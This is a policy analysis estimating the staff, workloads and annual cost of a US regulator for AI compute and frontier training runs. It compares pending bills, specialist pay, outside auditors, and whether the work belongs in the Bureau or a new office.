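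In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the most powerful models. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of rules, incident reports and licensing private auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The LessWrong article *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered", with fewer resources than the June draft offered the Center.

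The most ambitious proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It calls for a cabinet-level agency and a pause in advanced AI development until the agency is running. Their summary gives no staff numbers or budget, although the speed of hiring would decide how long the pause lasted. Companies waiting to resume work would have a strong reason to press the government to declare the agency ready before it had enough experts.

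A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress proposed something closer to a compute regulator, an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office that would have overseen frontier models, advanced chips and cloud infrastructure together. The bill did not become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but predicts that divided government will make the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

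### Workloads for an illustrative plan

Without a published staffing plan, the simplest approach is to estimate the work and divide it by the hours one person can do. For each function:

staff = units of work a year × hours per unit ÷ 1,700

The number of staff needed is the total hours of work per year divided by 1,700, the number of hours one person works in a year. For example, 300 inspections a year at 120 hours each take 36,000 hours, which requires about 21 people.

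The plan leaves export licensing with the Bureau and gives the new regulator everything else that compute oversight needs:

| Function | Units a year, small | Units a year, large | Hours per unit | Staff, small | Staff, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry: notices that chips have moved or changed owner | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| Tracing: location alerts | 3,000 | 12,000 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
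| Data-centre inspections abroad | 300 | 1,500 | 120 | 21 | 106 |
| Inspection of large US clusters | 24 visits | 15 sites | 120 per visit; 3,400 per site | 2 | 30 |
| Review of training-run reports | 24 | 60 | 250 | 4 | 9 |
| Technical evaluations | 12 | 30 | 3,400 | 24 | 60 |
| Investigations | 150 | 600 | 200 | 18 | 71 |
| Legal work | 60 | 200 | 200 | 7 | 24 |
| Secure computing | 5 systems | 10 systems | 3,400 | 10 | 20 |
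| Management and support, 15% | – | – | – | 15 | 56 |
| Total | | | | 114 | 428 |

The small version covers six developers and the large version 15, the most the Bureau expected its 2024 reporting proposal to reach. Each developer reports every quarter, and the regulator evaluates the developer's models twice a year. Each evaluation takes 3,400 hours, or three months of work for a team of eight.

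The 300 inspections abroad would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one diverting site if 1 per cent of sites divert chips and every inspection of a diverting site detects the diversion. In the large version, inspectors visit each of an assumed 1,000 sites once a year and make 500 unannounced return visits. There is no official public count of these data centres, so the true number could be well above or below 1,000. Each inspection takes three people one week, including travel, tracing the site's customers and writing the report.

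In the United States, the small version assumes that each developer has one large cluster, which inspectors visit every three months. The large version stations two people permanently at each of 15 clusters, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. The number of separate clusters that warrant this is another guess, because one developer may train at several sites and several developers may share one.

The alert counts are based on the assumption that software tracks 250,000 chips in the small version and a million in the large one, with one false alarm per thousand chips each month. At 200 hours per open case, each investigator would have eight or nine cases, which is within the range the Bureau gives for comparable agencies and far below its own average. The estimates for notices, legal matters and computer systems have the weakest basis, but doubling all three would add only 68 people to the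 large version, not counting extra managers.

### The assumptions that matter most

Doubling the number of inspections abroad would add 106 people to the large version, more than doubling any other workload would. The time each inspection takes matters just as much. At the Bureau's recent pace of two to four working days each, 1,500 inspections would need 14 to 28 people. That is enough time to count servers, but an inspector who also has to work out who is using them would need much longer.

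In the small version, technical evaluations are the largest item, slightly ahead of inspections. A regulator of this size would consist mainly of AI specialists, with a small inspectorate, while the large version would be mainly an inspectorate.

Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors sample individual chips for traces of training runs. Neither version includes this, and adding it could affect staffing more than all the factors above. At a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would need to check roughly 170,000 samples a year. That would take 170 more inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year, and 680 if each could check 250. At 10²⁶ operations, it would take only about 17 more at the faster rate. The choice of threshold could therefore affect the size of the regulator more than any decision about how often to visit data centres.

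### The annual bill

The plan prices three groups of staff separately. Inspectors and investigators cost $348,000 each, the average for the Bureau's enforcement positions in 2024. People who review reports, evaluate models or run secure systems cost $390,000 each, the figure for the experts in H.R. 7003. Everyone else costs $327,000, the Bureau's overall average.

| Annual cost, $ million | Small | Large |
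|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and investigators | 14.3 | 72.0 |
| Technical staff | 14.8 | 34.7 |
| Other staff | 11.4 | 43.2 |
| Registry and other systems | 6 | 25 |
| Computing for evaluations | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 52.5 | 189.9 |

The registry budget in the small version is roughly the annual spending on platforms and other expenses that the model-theft bill would require, and in the large version it is the annual cost of modernising the Bureau's systems. The computing budget assumes $500,000 per evaluation, which is a guess. A serious test of a leading model might cost several times that if the developer did not provide the computing power.

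The first year would cost more. The Bureau expects to pay $484,000 for a new enforcement position, so if all the inspectors and investigators started at once, the totals would rise to about $58 million and $218 million. In practice, hiring would take longer than a year, which would spread out the extra cost.

The $100 million a year in Obernolte and Trahan's draft is almost twice the cost of the small version and about half the cost of the large one. But the draft's Center has many other duties, and money alone would not ensure that it could hire the specialists.

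### Pay for machine-learning specialists

Reviewing training-run reports and evaluating models would take 28 specialists in the small version and 69 in the large one. They would have to judge whether a developer's account of a training run was plausible and whether a test had missed a dangerous ability. Most people with that experience work, or could work, for the companies the regulator would oversee.

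The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies have often advertised research and engineering jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares, which can be worth more than the salary. The UK AI Security Institute, which recruits from the same pool, has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, or roughly $190,000. This suggests that a government can attract some specialists for much less than the companies pay, although compliance work at a regulator may appeal to them less than research at an institute.

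Special hiring authorities could narrow the gap. H.R. 7003 would let the Bureau pay its 25 experts at rates comparable to those of senior-level federal employees, but the authority would expire after five years. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would go further, letting the Secretary of Commerce appoint scientists and engineers outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's official salary, which was just under $290,000 in 2025. It would also abolish a limit of 15 on special appointments at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

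President Trump proposed freezing most federal salaries in January 2027 but giving law-enforcement officers a 3.8 per cent rise, according to a summary published with Heckman (2026), *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*. The Bureau's special agents would presumably get the rise, but its engineers would not. For an engineer earning $190,000, the same rise would be worth about $7,200. That is small compared with what an AI company could offer, but the freeze would make engineers slightly harder to keep when the Bureau wants to hire 38 more of them.

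Paying each specialist an extra $200,000 would add only $5.6 million (11 per cent) to the budget of the small version and $13.8 million (7 per cent) to that of the large one. The main obstacle to such pay is therefore federal pay law, and perhaps the resentment of colleagues who earn half as much.

Hiring speed may be a harder problem. If the government could hire 25 experts a year, roughly the pace budget analysts expect under H.R. 7003, filling 69 posts would take nearly three years even if nobody left. The June draft would end the Center three years after becoming law, so the last specialists would arrive as it was closing. Candidates would know about the closing date when deciding whether to leave a permanent job.

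Secondments could help in the meantime. The draft would require the Center to report its workforce gaps each year and recommend rotations, fellowships and other ways of borrowing expertise from private companies. An engineer on loan from an AI company would bring current knowledge but could not credibly evaluate that company, and its rivals might object to showing the engineer their training records. Companies would have fewer such objections to researchers from universities or government laboratories, but fewer of those researchers have worked on the largest training runs.

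### What the Bureau's 2027 request would cover

The new enforcement staff the Bureau has requested could do much of the plan's work abroad but almost none of its work on training runs. The table compares the positions described by Kessler and in *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* with those in the large version of the plan. The Bureau's new staff would deal with all controlled goods, not only chips.

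| Function | Additional staff the Bureau wants for 2027 | Staff in the large version |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections abroad | 40 overseas officials | 106 |
| Investigations | 290 agents, presumably including most of the overseas officials | 71 |
| Registry, tracing and legal work | 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases | 76 |
| Inspection of US clusters | none | 30 |
| Training-run reports and evaluations | none | 69 |
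| Secure computing | none listed | 20 |

If a quarter of the 290 agents worked on AI chips, they would fill all the investigator posts in the large version. The small version's 300 inspections need 21 people, so the 40 overseas officials could carry them out if they spent slightly more than half of their time on data centres. Even if they worked only on data centres, they could do little more than a third of the large version's inspections.

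The 38 engineers, who would support enforcement cases and appear as expert witnesses, do not fit easily into the table. A few might know enough to help inspect a data centre, but their job would be to establish what a product is and whether it needed a licence, not to test models for dangerous abilities.

The Bureau's budget request for 2027 leaves out inspecting US clusters, reading developers' reports and evaluating models. This work would be fairly cheap, at about $19 million a year in the small version of the plan and $57 million in the large one, including a share of the management and the computing for evaluations. Those amounts are about 9 and 27 per cent of the $215 million increase the Bureau wants. Money is probably not the main reason for the omission, since the Bureau currently has no instruction to oversee domestic training runs.

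### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Several proposals would have private experts do most of the technical work. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* would require developers above its thresholds to have an independent audit every year. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed organisation to assess them at least every six months. A developer would have 14 days to respond to an assessment, the assessor would have seven more to comment on the response, and a report would go to the Under Secretary within 30 days.

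Using outside assessors could reduce the number of evaluators the regulator needs. Suppose the assessors carried out every evaluation in the plan, while the regulator spent 250 hours reading each report and repeated one evaluation in four. The regulator would then need about eight evaluators instead of 24 in the small version of the plan, and about 19 instead of 60 in the large one.

The country would still need as many specialists, because private assessors would have to employ them. But these firms could pay more, and one firm could serve several developers. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office monitor whether the market has enough capacity. If only two or three firms were qualified, the regulator might hesitate to revoke a firm's licence, since developers could be left with nobody to assess them.

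Payment creates another difficulty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent members of Congress a draft bill in 2026 that would also rely on outside evaluators, who would register with the Department of Commerce. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* points out that AI companies could pay these evaluators, which would create a conflict of interest. A Reuters report relayed in Persian by Mehr News Agency adds that the payment could not depend on the result. Even so, an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. The regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluator and billing the developer.

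A regulator also needs its own experts for emergencies. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Government lawyers would need someone who could explain the finding and answer the developer's scientists in court.

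The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order without going to court first. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days. Completing a 3,400-hour evaluation in that time would take about 16 people working on nothing else, or two-thirds of the evaluators in the small version. If outside assessors had replaced most of the government's team, the remaining eight people could not finish before the order lapsed.

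Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, could shorten that delay because they would already know the model and the staff. They might also see failed or abandoned training runs that never appear in a quarterly report. Two for each developer would mean 12 people in the small version of the plan and 30 in the large one. Like the NRC's resident inspectors, they would need to change posts periodically to avoid growing too close to the people they oversee.

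A regulator could rely only partly on existing audit arrangements. The White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies accepted outside auditors, is voluntary, so a regulator could not base its staffing plan on every company complying. Illinois has an audit law, but Baker Botts note that Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, and Illinois's could be among them. If Congress replaced state audits with federal ones, the new office would need to be ready to license auditors before the state requirements ended, or there would be a period with no required audits.

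Checks on chips are easier to delegate to outside parties than checks on training runs, because the work is more routine and a missing server is easier to recognise than a badly designed test. If Nvidia inspected its customers' sites and the regulator repeated about a quarter of the visits, the large version would need 27 inspectors abroad instead of 106.

### A new body or a larger Bureau

The most practical objection to a wholly separate regulator is that it would duplicate some of the Bureau's work. In both versions, more than half of the operational staff work on the registry, tracing, inspections abroad and investigations, and the Bureau already does related work. Its licence files show who bought the chips, and its agents have the legal powers to pursue smugglers. A second agency would have to copy those files or ask for them, and data centres abroad might receive inspectors from two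 parts of the same government. The Bureau already has trouble sharing its records with the Departments of Defense and Energy, and adding another agency could make this worse.

The training-run work overlaps much less. It concerns a handful of domestic companies, needs different specialists and depends on developers being willing to explain their methods in detail. A developer might speak more openly to a body that did not also decide its export licences. A separate office could employ the 30 to 99 people needed for this work while the Bureau kept track of the chips. The two would still need to exchange some data, because an unexplained gap between the chips delivered to a cluster and the training its owner reported would concern them both.

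Fees could address the objection that a new body would depend on the same congressional committees as the Bureau. The Center in Obernolte and Trahan's draft could charge large developers and licensed auditors for its costs and spend the money without waiting for an annual appropriation. This would protect it more than the NRC, whose budget Congress still sets. The fees would be minor for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. If six developers shared the $19 million cost of the small version's training-run work, each would pay about $3.2 million a year. If fifteen developers shared $57 million, each would pay $3.8 million.

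However, one clause in the draft could undermine this arrangement. If a company provided information to the Center under the Center's general duties, no level of government could use it "to regulate an activity" of that company. Those duties include receiving audit reports and referring problems to the Attorney General, so the clause seems to conflict with part of the Center's purpose. Secure funding and skilled staff would achieve little if the Center could not act on the information it received.

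A new body would have to compete with the Bureau for the same experts. If it offered Vice-Presidential pay while the Bureau kept ordinary salaries, its first recruits might be the Bureau's few remaining specialists in chips and AI. The government would keep these experts, but chip licensing would suffer. Congress could prevent this by giving both bodies the same pay authority. Combining H.R. 7003 and the June draft might roughly do this, although the two bills set different pay ceilings.

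Enlarging the Bureau instead would be quicker, because it already has offices, cleared staff, investigators and a network of officials abroad. Adding the 30 people for the small version's training-run work would increase its spring 2026 workforce by about 7 per cent. Its Defense Production Act survey power could provide a legal starting point. But GAO found that the Bureau had not assessed its long-term workforce needs, so Congress would have little assurance that new positions went where they were most needed. The training-run team would also compete with tariff investigations and licences for the attention of the Bureau's leaders, and it might lose staff to that work whenever priorities changed.

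A separate office inside the Department of Commerce would protect against some of this. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would rank alongside the Bureau's head and have a distinct mission. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so the office could still face the kind of political direction that has delayed some of the Bureau's decisions. An independent commission would have more protection, but it would need its own buildings, personnel office and secure network, and would probably take longer to begin inspections.

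The staffing figures support dividing the work between the Bureau and a small new office. The Bureau would keep the registry, foreign inspections and smuggling cases, since its 2027 request already seeks most of the staff for them. The new office, with special pay and fee income, would oversee training runs, and outside assessors would do part of the testing. If the office started near the size of the small version, it could record how long each report and evaluation took, and Congress could use those records to decide whether the work needed 30 people or 99.
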